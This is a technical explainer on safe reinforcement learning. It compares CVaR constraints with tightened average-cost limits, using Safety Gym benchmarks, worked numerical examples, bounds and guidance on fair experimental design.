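# Whether CVaR constraints outperform tightened expected-cost limits in deep safe reinforcement learning

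## What do an average-cost limit and a CVaR limit each ask of an agent?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm below a limit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions, such as a robot's controller) acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into what it does, to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures danger or damage separately from success at the task, and the limit applies to this cost. In deep safe reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy.

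The cost varies from one attempt at the task to the next, so a designer has to define what counts as too much. Designers usually limit the average cost per attempt. They can instead limit the average cost of only the worst attempts, a statistic known in finance as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. A designer who worries about bad attempts can switch to a CVaR limit, or keep the average limit and lower it.

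### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that much of the later evidence comes from. In its Goal task, a small robot drives to a marked circle, which jumps to a new random place each time the robot arrives. Scattered over the ground are hazards, circular areas that the robot can drive through but should not. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts 1,000 time steps, and every step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot following the same policy may have a clear path in one episode and meet a cluster of hazards in the next.

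An agent's cost return is the total cost it accumulates in one episode. Under a fixed policy, the cost return varies randomly from episode to episode, and every safety limit discussed here bounds some statistic of its distribution.

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. If c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs at successive steps, the expected-cost constraint is

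E(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d

where E denotes the average over episodes and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that gives later costs less weight. Ray and colleagues set γ to 1 for this purpose and d to 25, so their robot may spend on average 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards. Other papers write the limit differently. *TRC* (2023), which presents a CVaR method, puts d/(1 − γ) on the right-hand side, so that d is a cost per step. The difference is not cosmetic: a steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over an undiscounted episode, but to only 2.5 with γ at 0.99.

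Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the expected-cost constraint became so popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward. Expectations also add, so the expected total of reward plus λ times cost equals expected reward plus λ times expected cost, for any number λ. An algorithm that can estimate and improve expected reward can therefore handle expected cost with the same methods. Benchmarks adopted the constraint too. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, as designed around budgets for expected cumulative cost.

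### The worst tenth of episodes

CVaR at tail fraction α is the mean cost return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.1 it is the mean of the worst tenth, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. A CVaR constraint requires this value, rather than the overall mean, to be at most d.

Papers define α inconsistently. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) use it for the confidence level, so a higher α means a smaller tail, although they also refer once to the worst "α-fraction" of losses. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise averages over the worst 1 − α of episodes. Ray and colleagues, who mention CVaR as a possible constraint, use α for the tail fraction. From here on, α always means the tail fraction, so a confidence level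 of 0.9 becomes α = 0.1.

Two invented agents show what separates the statistics. Each row lists the cost returns of twenty episodes, from lowest to highest.

| Agent | Cost returns | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15, 15, 16, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 21, 22, 22, 23, 23, 24, 24, 26 | 20 | 25 |
| Erratic | 0, 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 22, 100, 140 | 20 | 120 |

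The worst tenth of twenty episodes is two episodes, so the last column is the mean of the two largest entries. Both agents easily satisfy an expected-cost limit of 25, but only the steady agent satisfies a CVaR limit of 25. The erratic agent is safer in most episodes, but in two it spends at least a tenth of its time inside hazards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, draws the same contrast with two bell curves centred on d, and points out that an expectation constraint cannot be used to tell which is preferable.

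Sorting episodes is awkward inside a training algorithm, so most methods start from a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Chow and colleagues adopt. With Z for the cost return and α as the tail fraction, it reads

CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) · E(max(Z − ν, 0)) }

For any threshold ν, the formula takes the amount by which each episode's cost exceeds ν (zero if it does not), averages that excess over all episodes, divides by α and adds ν back. The CVaR is the smallest value this can produce across all choices of ν. For the erratic agent with ν = 22, two episodes exceed the threshold, by 78 and 118. The average excess over all twenty episodes is 9.8. Dividing by 0.1 gives 98, and adding 22 gives 120, as in the table. A poorly chosen threshold gives a result that is too high; ν = 10, for example, yields 135.5. The best ν is the value at risk, the cost at the edge of the tail. The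 formula turns a statement about the worst episodes into an average over all of them, but ν must also be learned.

The effect of a CVaR limit also depends on the quantity it applies to. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies CVaR to a quantity measured at every step, such as the robot's speed or, in navigation tasks, a 0-or-1 indicator of whether the robot is in violation. For a 0-or-1 indicator, the tail adds little information beyond the mean. If 2.5% of steps are unsafe, the worst tenth of steps contains all of them and has a mean of 0.25, ten times the overall mean. A CVaR limit on single steps is then equivalent to an average limit one-tenth as large. CVaR is more informative when applied to the whole episode's cost return, because bad steps can be concentrated in a few episodes.

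### How PPO-Lagrangian and CPO hold the average down

Two algorithms serve as the usual baselines. PPO-Lagrangian builds on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps and discourages each new policy from straying far from the last. The Lagrangian version subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to the cost times a weight λ, and learns λ along the way. After each batch of episodes it replaces λ by

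max(0, λ + η(mean cost − d))

where η is a learning rate. If the robot averages 40 hazard steps against a limit of 25, λ goes up and hazards weigh more heavily in the next update. If it averages 10, λ comes down and the robot can afford to cut corners. The scheme is simple but touchy. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, who also published a library of safe algorithms called SafePO, report that a high learning rate for λ makes it swing back and forth, while a low one slows convergence. In their runs PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the limit than CPO did.

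*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a trust-region method. Each update can choose only policies close to the current one, as measured by average KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. Within that region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted mean cost is at most d. The predictions come from episodes under the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that they match the true value and slope at that policy, so they are reliable only near it. To make the problem solvable for a neural network, CPO uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. Solving this approximate problem also gives the penalty weight, so CPO recalculates it at every update, whereas λ rises and falls gradually. If the sampled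 estimates still break the limit, a line search shortens the step. When no policy in the region satisfies the approximate constraint, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes the step that lowers cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues prove that, if the update is solved exactly, the mean cost after it is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost at any single state from taking the new policy's action there. With SafePO's settings for CPO (γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01), the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is loose, and it applies only to the mean cost.

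Studies disagree on whether CPO or methods with a learned multiplier, such as PPO-Lagrangian, keep to the cost limit better in practice. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO followed the limit almost exactly on simple tasks, while a method with a learned multiplier went both above and below it. Ray and colleagues found the reverse on the eighteen constrained Safety Gym tasks. On a scale where PPO without any constraint scores 1, CPO ended with a violation of 0.593 and a reward of 0.784, against 0.026 and 0.24 for PPO-Lagrangian. Ji and colleagues then ran both on the easier constrained version of the Goal task with d = 25, and both exceeded the limit. PPO-Lagrangian finished with a mean cost of 37.6 and a reward of 12.5, and CPO with 27.4 and 20.5. A trained agent's mean cost can therefore differ from the chosen limit d, and a comparison based only on d can be badly misleading.

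### Three ways to estimate the tail

To enforce a CVaR constraint, an algorithm first needs an estimate of CVaR. There are three common routes.

*Sampled worst episodes.* The algorithm runs a batch of episodes and works from the costliest ones, either by sorting the episodes or by learning ν in the formula above alongside the policy and the multiplier, as Chow and colleagues do. CPPO, a CVaR version of PPO, takes this approach. The difficulty is that each batch contains few of these episodes. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for the smaller robots, which is thirty episodes, so the worst tenth is three episodes.

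CVaR can be estimated from the mean and variance of cost returns if they are assumed to be Gaussian. At α = 0.1, it would then equal the mean plus about 1.755 standard deviations, both of which can be learned from every episode. TRC, which Oh developed with Dohyeong Kim, uses this estimate inside a trust-region update. The estimate is less accurate when the tail is long. For the steady agent in the table, it gives 25.4, close to the true 25, but for the erratic agent it gives about 80, while the true figure is 120.

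A critic is a network that predicts future cost from the current situation. It can predict a series of quantiles instead of a single average. These are the levels that the cost stays below in 10% of cases, 20% of cases and so on, and the mean of the highest ones estimates CVaR. This method doesn't assume that costs follow a bell curve, but the critic still has few examples of rare, high costs to learn from.

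### Lowering the number instead

A tightened expected-cost limit needs none of this because it uses the same code with a smaller d. In SafePO, the cost limit is a single setting, 25 by default, and a researcher who wants fewer bad episodes can lower it to 15 or 5 and train again.

When Achiam and colleagues introduced CPO, they recommended a safety margin because their approximations let some violations through. They added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, so that the constrained quantity overstated the true cost. Inflating the cost under a fixed limit tightens the constraint, as lowering the limit does, and in their tests it generally improved compliance with the true limit.

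The effect of lowering the limit is less predictable. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, ran ten standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with limits of 0 and 15. On the harder version of the Goal task with the limit at 0, PPO-Lagrangian still averaged a cost of 42. They attribute such failures to λ being able only to rise under a zero limit, which makes the results depend heavily on its initial value. CPO reduced the mean cost to 9.3, but its reward fell below zero. Raising the limit to 15 made the algorithms clearly less safe on the easier tasks without substantially improving reward, and modestly increased reward on the harder ones.

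CPO's mean cost of 9.3 also obscures how unevenly costs were spread across episodes. In that experiment, 86% of episodes had no cost, so the other 14% must have averaged about 66, and the worst tenth at least as much. Even with the strictest possible average limit, the trained agents looked more like the erratic agent than the steady one.

A CVaR limit of 25 is, however, stricter than an average limit of 25, because CVaR is never below the mean. Even the steady agent, which has no troublesome tail, meets the CVaR limit only because its mean is as low as 20. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that, at the same threshold, a multiplier update driven by CVaR always raises λ at least as much as one driven by the mean, or lowers it no faster. An agent trained under the CVaR limit may therefore have milder bad episodes simply because it was under more pressure to avoid cost of any kind.

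The erratic agent can improve in two different ways. Suppose it halves its cost in every episode. Its mean drops from 20 to 10 and its CVaR from 120 to 60. If it instead leaves eighteen episodes unchanged and reduces the cost of the two disasters to 22 each, its mean drops to almost the same level, 10.2, but its CVaR drops to 22. The gap between 60 and 22 is a tail-specific effect, a fall in CVaR beyond what the fall in mean cost alone would bring. If CVaR constraints produce such a gap in trained agents, they reduce cost in the worst episodes in particular. Otherwise, they only make the limit stricter, which a smaller d would do with less effort.

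## When can a lower average limit do the work of a CVaR limit?

How far a designer must lower d depends on how far CVaR can lie above the mean. Costs in safe reinforcement learning are normally zero or positive, and for such costs the distance has a ceiling. Under any policy,

mean ≤ CVaR ≤ mean / α

The left half holds because the average cost of the worst episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. The right half follows from setting the threshold ν = 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Costs are nonnegative, so the excess over the threshold is the whole cost, and the formula gives the mean divided by α. CVaR is the formula's minimum over all thresholds, so it cannot exceed this value. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses the same substitution to find an upper bound on the best threshold.

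Both bounds also follow from a formula that *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) builds on. In this formula, CVaR is the highest mean cost an adversary can cause by changing how often each kind of episode occurs. The adversary can multiply any frequency by up to 1/α, provided that the frequencies still add up to one. Changing nothing gives the ordinary mean, so CVaR cannot be lower than that. At α = 0.1, no kind of episode can become more than ten times as frequent, so CVaR can be at most ten times the mean.

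An average cost of at most αd therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most d, whatever the distribution of costs. Any policy that meets this CVaR constraint also has an average cost of at most d. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, an average limit of 2.5 is sufficient, but it may be far stricter than necessary. The steady and erratic agents both had an average cost of 20, which allows a CVaR anywhere from 20 to 200. The steady agent's CVaR was 25 and the erratic agent's was 120.

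The guarantee fails if costs can be negative. For example, an agent whose cost return is +100 or −100 with equal probability has a mean of 0 and a CVaR of 100. If costs are non-negative and the designer tolerates none (d = 0), CVaR has no advantage in principle, because αd is also 0 and both constraints require the same thing, that practically no episode has any cost.

### With exact optimisation, CVaR cannot lose

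If a policy trained under an average limit m has a CVaR of at most d, it satisfies the CVaR constraint. An exact optimiser finds the highest-reward policy that satisfies this constraint, so its policy has at least as high a reward, as long as both searches cover the same class of policies. This holds for every m, including the best of a hundred values the designer tried.

The two-sided inequality also limits how much the CVaR constraint can gain. Write R(m) for the best reward under an average limit of m. Then

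R(αd) ≤ best reward under the CVaR constraint ≤ R(d)

since the policies that meet the average limit αd all meet the CVaR constraint, and the policies that meet the CVaR constraint all meet the average limit d. Ordinary expected-cost training can estimate both outer values. If an agent earns nearly as much at a limit of 2.5 as at 25, a CVaR limit of 25 has little reward to recover, however the tail behaves. The SB-TRPO results on the easier Safety-Gymnasium tasks point that way, but the algorithms often missed their limits, so their rewards are only a rough guide to the best attainable ones.

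Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for a different tail constraint, which requires the agent to stay inside a safe set for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ guarantees this, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them. With δ = 0.05 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the average limit is 0.05 unsafe steps, while a policy that meets the probability constraint may average as many as 50, if one episode in twenty is unsafe from start to finish. That is a factor of 1,000, whereas the corresponding factor for CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise point out for robot control that a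 suitable cumulative-cost constraint can imply a probability constraint but is not equivalent to it.

Chen and colleagues also show that using the tightened average limit reduces reward by at most the difference between the looser and stricter average limits, multiplied by the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the stricter problem. The same derivation works for CVaR if the policy class includes random mixtures of policies, and the bound becomes λ(1 − α)d, where λ is the extra reward per unit of extra average cost when the limit is αd. For d = 25 and α = 0.1, the bound is 22.5λ. When cost is easy to avoid, λ is small, so a CVaR constraint could add little reward over the tightened average limit.

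A CVaR method and a tightened limit can be compared fairly if they choose from the same policies and both satisfy the same CVaR limit. If the CVaR method then earns less reward, the cause must be estimation or optimisation. Estimates from a few tail episodes are noisy. An estimate can also be biased, in which case the algorithm enforces a different constraint from the intended one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* gives an extreme example from EcoAnt, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. For the trained policies, a Gaussian with the right mean and variance underestimated the chance of exceeding the cost limit by a factor of about two million.

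The condition about one policy class matters because the best policy under a CVaR limit may depend on the cost already incurred in an episode. Under an average limit, that cost has no bearing on the best next action, because expected costs add. Under a CVaR limit, only the cost beyond the threshold ν counts, and it is weighted by 1/α, so a robot that has already spent ν steps in hazards should take more care than one that has spent none there. Chow and colleagues, in their work on percentile criteria, therefore add the running cost to the state on which the policy depends. A network whose only input is the robot's surroundings may be unable to represent the best CVaR policy. Within that smaller class, the CVaR constraint still cannot do worse than a lower average limit, but its advantage may be smaller.

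### Tasks in which the two limits coincide

Suppose that, among the policies an agent can choose from, a higher mean cost always comes with a higher CVaR. A CVaR limit then rules out exactly the policies whose mean cost is above some number. An average limit set at that number rules out the same policies, so the best policies are the same under either limit. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev, 2018) gives formulas that can be used to compute the number for several families of cost distributions.

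If every policy has Gaussian costs with the same standard deviation σ, the equivalent average limit at α = 0.1 is d − 1.755σ. With d = 25 and σ = 5, this limit is 16.2, well above the guaranteed 2.5. If σ differs between policies, the two constraints may no longer be equivalent, because a policy with a slightly higher mean can have a lower CVaR if its spread is much smaller.

Exponential costs have many cheap episodes and progressively fewer expensive ones. For them

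CVaR = mean × (1 + ln(1/α))

which is 3.3 times the mean at α = 0.1, so a CVaR limit of 25 is an average limit of 7.6. The ratio is constant because exponential distributions differ only in scale: doubling every cost doubles both the mean and CVaR. Any other family whose members differ only in scale behaves in the same way, as the erratic agent did when it halved all its costs.

| Shape of the cost return, the same for all policies | CVaR at α = 0.1 as a multiple of the mean | Average limit equivalent to CVaR ≤ 25 |
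|---|---|---|
| Same cost in every episode | 1 | 25 |
| Exponential | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Lognormal, log-scale standard deviation 1 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Any cost at all in at most a tenth of episodes | 10 | 2.5 |

The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, which gets heavier as its exponent approaches 1. The last row is the extreme case, in which the worst tenth of episodes contains the entire cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* treats this case as a separate regime of sparse costs, in which the cost at the edge of the tail is zero. CPO's agents came close to this case under a zero limit, with some cost in 14% of their episodes.

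A heavy tail does not by itself give CVaR an advantage. If all policies share the Pareto exponent 1.1, the worst episodes are terrible, yet an average limit of 3.1 allows the same policies as a CVaR limit of 25. The two kinds of limit differ when policies can change the shape of the cost distribution. A policy with exponent 1.5 and a mean of 5 has a CVaR of 23, while one with exponent 4 and a mean of 10 has a CVaR of only 18. A CVaR limit of 20 allows only the second policy, although the first policy's mean is half as large.

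The table also shows that the guaranteed limit can be much stricter than necessary. With exponential costs, 2.5 is a third of the average cost that the CVaR constraint allows. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* distinguishes inequality slack, which arises when a constraint is stricter than the aim behind it, from optimiser slack, which arises when an algorithm settles inside its constraint. The paper's method replaces a limit on the probability of high cost with a stricter condition on mean and variance. On EcoAnt, its violation probability was 0.2% where 2% was allowed, and the whole gap was inequality slack. A designer can remove this slack by measuring CVaR after each run and adjusting the average limit, so the tuned limit is a stronger alternative to a CVaR constraint than the guaranteed one.

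### Three routes

Even a perfectly tuned average limit can be a poor substitute for a CVaR limit. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by three routes, and the designer sets a CVaR limit of 20 at α = 0.1.

| Route | Reward | Cost return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 in 5% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 5 | 50 |
| B | 9 | always 15 | 15 | 15 |
| C | 4 | always 2 | 2 | 2 |

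Route A's CVaR is 50, the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes. That tenth consists of the 5% that cost 100 and another 5% that cost nothing. Because 95% of all episodes tie at zero, the edge of the tail is also at zero, and averaging every episode at or above it would include all of them and wrongly give 5. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) avoids this error by counting only enough of the tied episodes to fill the tail.

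If the robot must commit to a single route, the CVaR constraint permits B and C, and the robot takes B for a reward of 9. No average limit makes the robot choose B, because A has a higher reward and a lower mean cost. With a limit of 5 or more, the robot takes A. A limit between 2 and 5 permits only C, and a limit below 2 permits no route. The highest reward a tightened limit can achieve while keeping CVaR within 20 is therefore 4, from C.

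Adjusting a penalty weight does not make B the best route. Under PPO-Lagrangian, A scores 10 − 5λ and B scores 9 − 15λ, so A leads B by 1 + 10λ, and the gap grows as λ rises. Once λ passes 2, the best route changes directly from A to C.

The CVaR formula penalizes the routes differently. With a threshold of ν = 15, B and C incur no penalty because they never exceed it. A exceeds it by 85 in 5% of episodes, an average excess of 4.25, which becomes 42.5 after division by α. The scores are 10 − 42.5λ for A, 9 for B and 4 for C, so B scores highest once λ exceeds about 0.024.

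A real policy can also randomise, for example by choosing its route at the start of each episode with fixed probabilities. This makes more options available under the average limit and narrows the gap.

Take the CVaR constraint first, and let the robot choose A with probability p and B otherwise. The worst tenth then contains every disaster, a share 0.05p of all episodes at cost 100, and the remaining 0.1 − 0.05p at cost 15. So

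CVaR = (100 × 0.05p + 15 × (0.1 − 0.05p)) / 0.1 = 15 + 42.5p

Setting this equal to 20 gives p = 0.118. The reward is 9 + p, or about 9.1, and the mean cost is 15 − 10p, or 13.8. Using C in some episodes would reduce reward without lowering the CVaR, as long as B still fills the rest of the tail.

Under an average limit, the robot still never uses B, since moving any share of its episodes from B to A raises the reward and lowers the mean. It mixes A and C. If it takes A with probability q,

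mean = 2 + 3q

reward = 4 + 6q

CVaR = (100 × 0.05q + 2 × (0.1 − 0.05q)) / 0.1 = 2 + 49q

CVaR reaches 20 at q = 0.367. The average limit that produces this mixture is 3.1, and the reward is 6.2. A higher limit would violate the CVaR bound and a lower one would reduce the reward, so 6.2 is the highest reward that tightening the average limit can achieve within the bound.

| Constraint | Routes taken | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
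|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit 2 (the guaranteed αd) | C only | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average limit 3.1 (the best tightened limit) | 37% A, 63% C | 6.2 | 3.1 | 20 |
| CVaR limit 20 | 12% A, 88% B | 9.1 | 13.8 | 20 |

The CVaR agent earns almost 50% more reward than its best rival at the same CVaR, and has disasters in 0.6% of episodes rather than 1.8%. But its mean cost is more than four times as high. If every unit of cost matters, as with wear on a machine, a designer might well prefer the agent in the middle row.

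The example also shows how a CVaR algorithm can fail to find the best policy within its limit. Suppose training has reached the mixture of 37% A and 63% C, and the algorithm tries moving one percentage point of episodes from C to B. In the tail, those episodes cost 15 and replace episodes that cost 2, so CVaR rises by 1.3. To bring CVaR back to 20, the robot must take A about 2.7 percentage points less often, and its reward falls overall. Further steps in the same direction lower the reward to about 5.2, by which point B accounts for 9% of episodes and fills the rest of the tail. After that, taking B more often leaves CVaR unchanged, and the reward climbs to 9.1. An algorithm that moves in small improving steps would stay at 6.2, the same reward the tightened limit gives. Chow and colleagues prove only that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, and the mixture of A and C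 is one.

### What makes the gap large

The CVaR constraint has a useful advantage here only if the steady route, B, earns nearly as much as the risky one and the cautious fallback, C, earns much less. If B's reward fell below about 5.7, the mixture of A and C would be the best policy under the CVaR constraint too, and a tightened limit would lose nothing. If C earned 8.5, few designers would bother with CVaR to reach 9.1.

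For a lower average limit to fail, the risky route must also have a low average cost, which means that its disasters must be rare. If Route A cost 100 in 20% of episodes rather than 5%, its mean would be 20, above B's, and lowering the average limit would push the robot from A towards B. An average limit of about 15.1 would then produce the same mixture as the CVaR limit of 20, which is 97% B and 3% A, for a reward of 9.03.

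Finally, the cost has to come in large lumps. Suppose Route A consisted of a hundred separate crossings, each with an independent 5% chance of costing 1. The mean would still be 5, but good and bad luck would largely cancel out within an episode, and CVaR would drop from 50 to about 9. Route A would then meet the CVaR limit, and the robot would have no reason to take B under either kind of constraint.

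## What would a fair comparison have to hold equal?

Only experiments can show whether real tasks resemble the three routes, but the usual experiment cannot show this. Researchers train one agent under an average limit of 25 and another under a CVaR limit of 25, then compare their costs and rewards. Suppose that costs are exponential under every policy, so that a CVaR limit of 25 at α = 0.1 is equivalent to an average limit of 7.6. The agent with the average limit ends with a mean cost of 25 and a CVaR of 83, while the agent with the CVaR limit ends with a mean cost of 7.6 and a CVaR of 25. The CVaR constraint appears to have reduced the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes by 70%. A critic could equally argue that it made the agent too cautious and reduced its reward, but both effects come entirely from the stricter limit.

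Using the same limit for mean cost and CVaR is reasonable for judging trained agents. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call an agent tail-safe if its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at most 25, which is also the limit on mean cost in training. They acknowledge that the CVaR test is stricter, but they apply it to every agent. The shared limit becomes a problem when it is used as the training constraint, with some agents held to it on mean cost and others on CVaR.

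### Two sweeps and two comparisons

A fair comparison would first have to use the same optimiser for both methods. On the easier constrained version of the Goal task, Tetteh and Fleming measured PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which applies the same kind of learned penalty to a trust-region method. Both had a limit of 25 on average cost, and their mean costs were similar, at 55 and 47 respectively, but their CVaRs were 229 and 110. If a CVaR method used the trust-region optimiser and its baseline used PPO, a gap of that size could be mistaken for an effect of the constraint. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *GUARD*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, by building every algorithm on the same trust-region method, with the same network size and training procedure.

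The critic should match too. A CVaR method often comes with a quantile critic, which may predict costs better regardless of the constraint. The baseline can use the same critic and average all the quantiles to get the mean. This also provides a check on the code, because the CVaR method should reproduce the baseline at α = 1. If it does not, something other than the constraint differs. Both methods also need the same amount of training. Tetteh and Fleming trained their full method on one running task for half as many steps as its simplified variants, so they decline to compare the rewards.

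For d = 25 and α = 0.1, a sweep of the average limit could use 25, 16, 10, 6.3, 4 and 2.5, ending at the guaranteed limit αd. Algorithms often miss their limits, so the sweep should continue until the measured mean cost falls to αd. The CVaR method needs its own sweep, over d or α. An average limit of 25 allows a CVaR as high as 250, so the CVaR limits may have to go well above 25 for the two sets of agents to overlap.

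Each trained agent then becomes a point on a plot of reward against measured CVaR, and the best points for each method form its reward–CVaR frontier. The main comparison is between the two methods' rewards at equal measured CVaR. Matching the CVaR setting used in training isn't enough, because that setting can refer to a different quantity. For example, Tetteh and Fleming's method penalises the worst quarter of predicted discounted costs from the current state onwards, while their evaluation uses the worst tenth of undiscounted episode totals. Their evaluation also removes the random variation from the agent's actions, which can change its costs, so this needs to be done for both methods or neither.

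Straight lines between the points on such a plot can understate CVaR. Choosing at random between two agents at the start of each episode gives a reward and a mean cost on the line between theirs, but the CVaR is often higher than the line indicates and never lower. Filling a large gap in the frontier therefore calls for more training runs.

A second comparison holds mean cost equal and checks which method has the lower CVaR. This isolates the tail-specific effect, but reward still has to be reported because an agent could lower its CVaR by doing less of the task. The comparison works only where the two methods' sweeps overlap in mean cost. With the three routes, no average limit produces a mean cost above 5, so the CVaR agent with a mean cost of 13.8 has no counterpart, and its advantage appears only when CVaR is held equal.

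Published frontiers can fall short of this design even when they plot the right quantities. In *BCPPO*, which introduces a PPO variant, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) plot reward against CVaR for seven methods, with one configuration each. They state that they did not sweep the cost limits, so a method's position on the plot may depend more on its configuration than on its type of constraint.

### Which constraint failed?

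A baseline may have high tail costs simply because it exceeds its own average limit. In Tetteh and Fleming's test, TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 47, almost twice the limit of 25, so its CVaR of 110 is weak evidence of what that limit would achieve if the algorithm enforced it. Researchers can correct for this by tuning the penalty, or by lowering the limit given to the algorithm until the measured mean is within the intended one.

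CPO did meet the limit on the same task, with a mean cost of 19, but its CVaR was 139, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for 73% of its total cost. Meeting the average limit despite a bad tail is the case that motivates CVaR constraints, but it motivates tightened limits just as much. Such cases may be uncommon. Of the 175 policies that Hou and colleagues trained, 18 met the limit in mean cost but exceeded it in CVaR.

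A CVaR method can also miss its CVaR limit. Tetteh and Fleming tried two approaches that target the tail directly. One adjusted the penalty weight using the costs of the last ten training episodes, and the other added a quantile critic. CVaR stayed above about 130 on the easier Goal task as reward approached zero, and between 200 and 420 on a button-pressing task, again with almost no reward. These agents never satisfied a CVaR limit of 25, so we cannot use them to judge the benefit of satisfying one. The cause might be the optimiser, or there might be no policy that meets the limit and still performs the task. A comparison is more informative on tasks where at least one agent, trained by any method, meets the limit with a useful reward.

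Ranking rules can hide these distinctions. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that violates its constraint below every agent that satisfies it. If the two agents have different constraints, an average-limited agent with a CVaR of 83 ranks above a CVaR-limited agent with a CVaR of 27, because only the first satisfies its own constraint.

### How many episodes does a tail estimate need?

At α = 0.05, 20 evaluation episodes put one episode in the tail, 100 put five there and 1,000 put fifty. The appendix of *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) shows that the CVaR estimate is approximately normal for large samples. Its standard error is about

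SD of max(Z − ν, 0) / (α√n)

where n is the number of episodes and ν is again the cost at the edge of the tail. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* accordingly treats αn as the effective sample size for a CVaR constraint.

For exponential costs, the error has an exact formula. If the k costliest of n episodes form the tail, the estimate has variance

mean² × (1/k + 1/(k+1)² + 1/(k+2)² + … + 1/n²)

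With a mean cost of 10, the true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 40.

| Evaluation episodes | Episodes in the tail | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36.0 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 39.0 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 39.9 | 2.0 |

With 20 episodes, the estimate is the largest cost observed, as Hou and colleagues point out about their own evaluation. In this example, it falls between 18 and 67 in 95% of evaluations. Two agents' estimates must differ by about 17 before sampling error is an unlikely explanation if each agent is evaluated on 100 episodes, or by about 5.5 if each is evaluated on 1,000. Tetteh and Fleming's protocol uses 100 episodes at α = 0.1, so ten episodes are in the tail. If costs are exponential, the estimate's standard deviation is then 13% of the true CVaR.

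The averages in the table are also too low. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that the standard estimator is biased, although the bias disappears as the sample grows. The bias is downward because the estimate is the minimum of Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula over all thresholds for that sample, which cannot exceed the formula's value at the true threshold. Agents therefore tend to look safer when evaluated on fewer episodes, so a CVaR from 20 episodes is not comparable with one from 1,000.

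Rare disasters make CVaR even harder to estimate. Route A has a disaster in 5% of episodes, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 100. An evaluation of 20 episodes has a 36% chance of including no disaster, which would make the estimated CVaR zero. With 100 episodes, the chance is 0.6%.

Guarantees that hold for any distribution require far more data. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) quotes a bound by Brown. If costs lie between 0 and 1,000, as in the Goal task, then with 95% confidence the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by at most

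1,000 × √(5 ln 60 / (αn))

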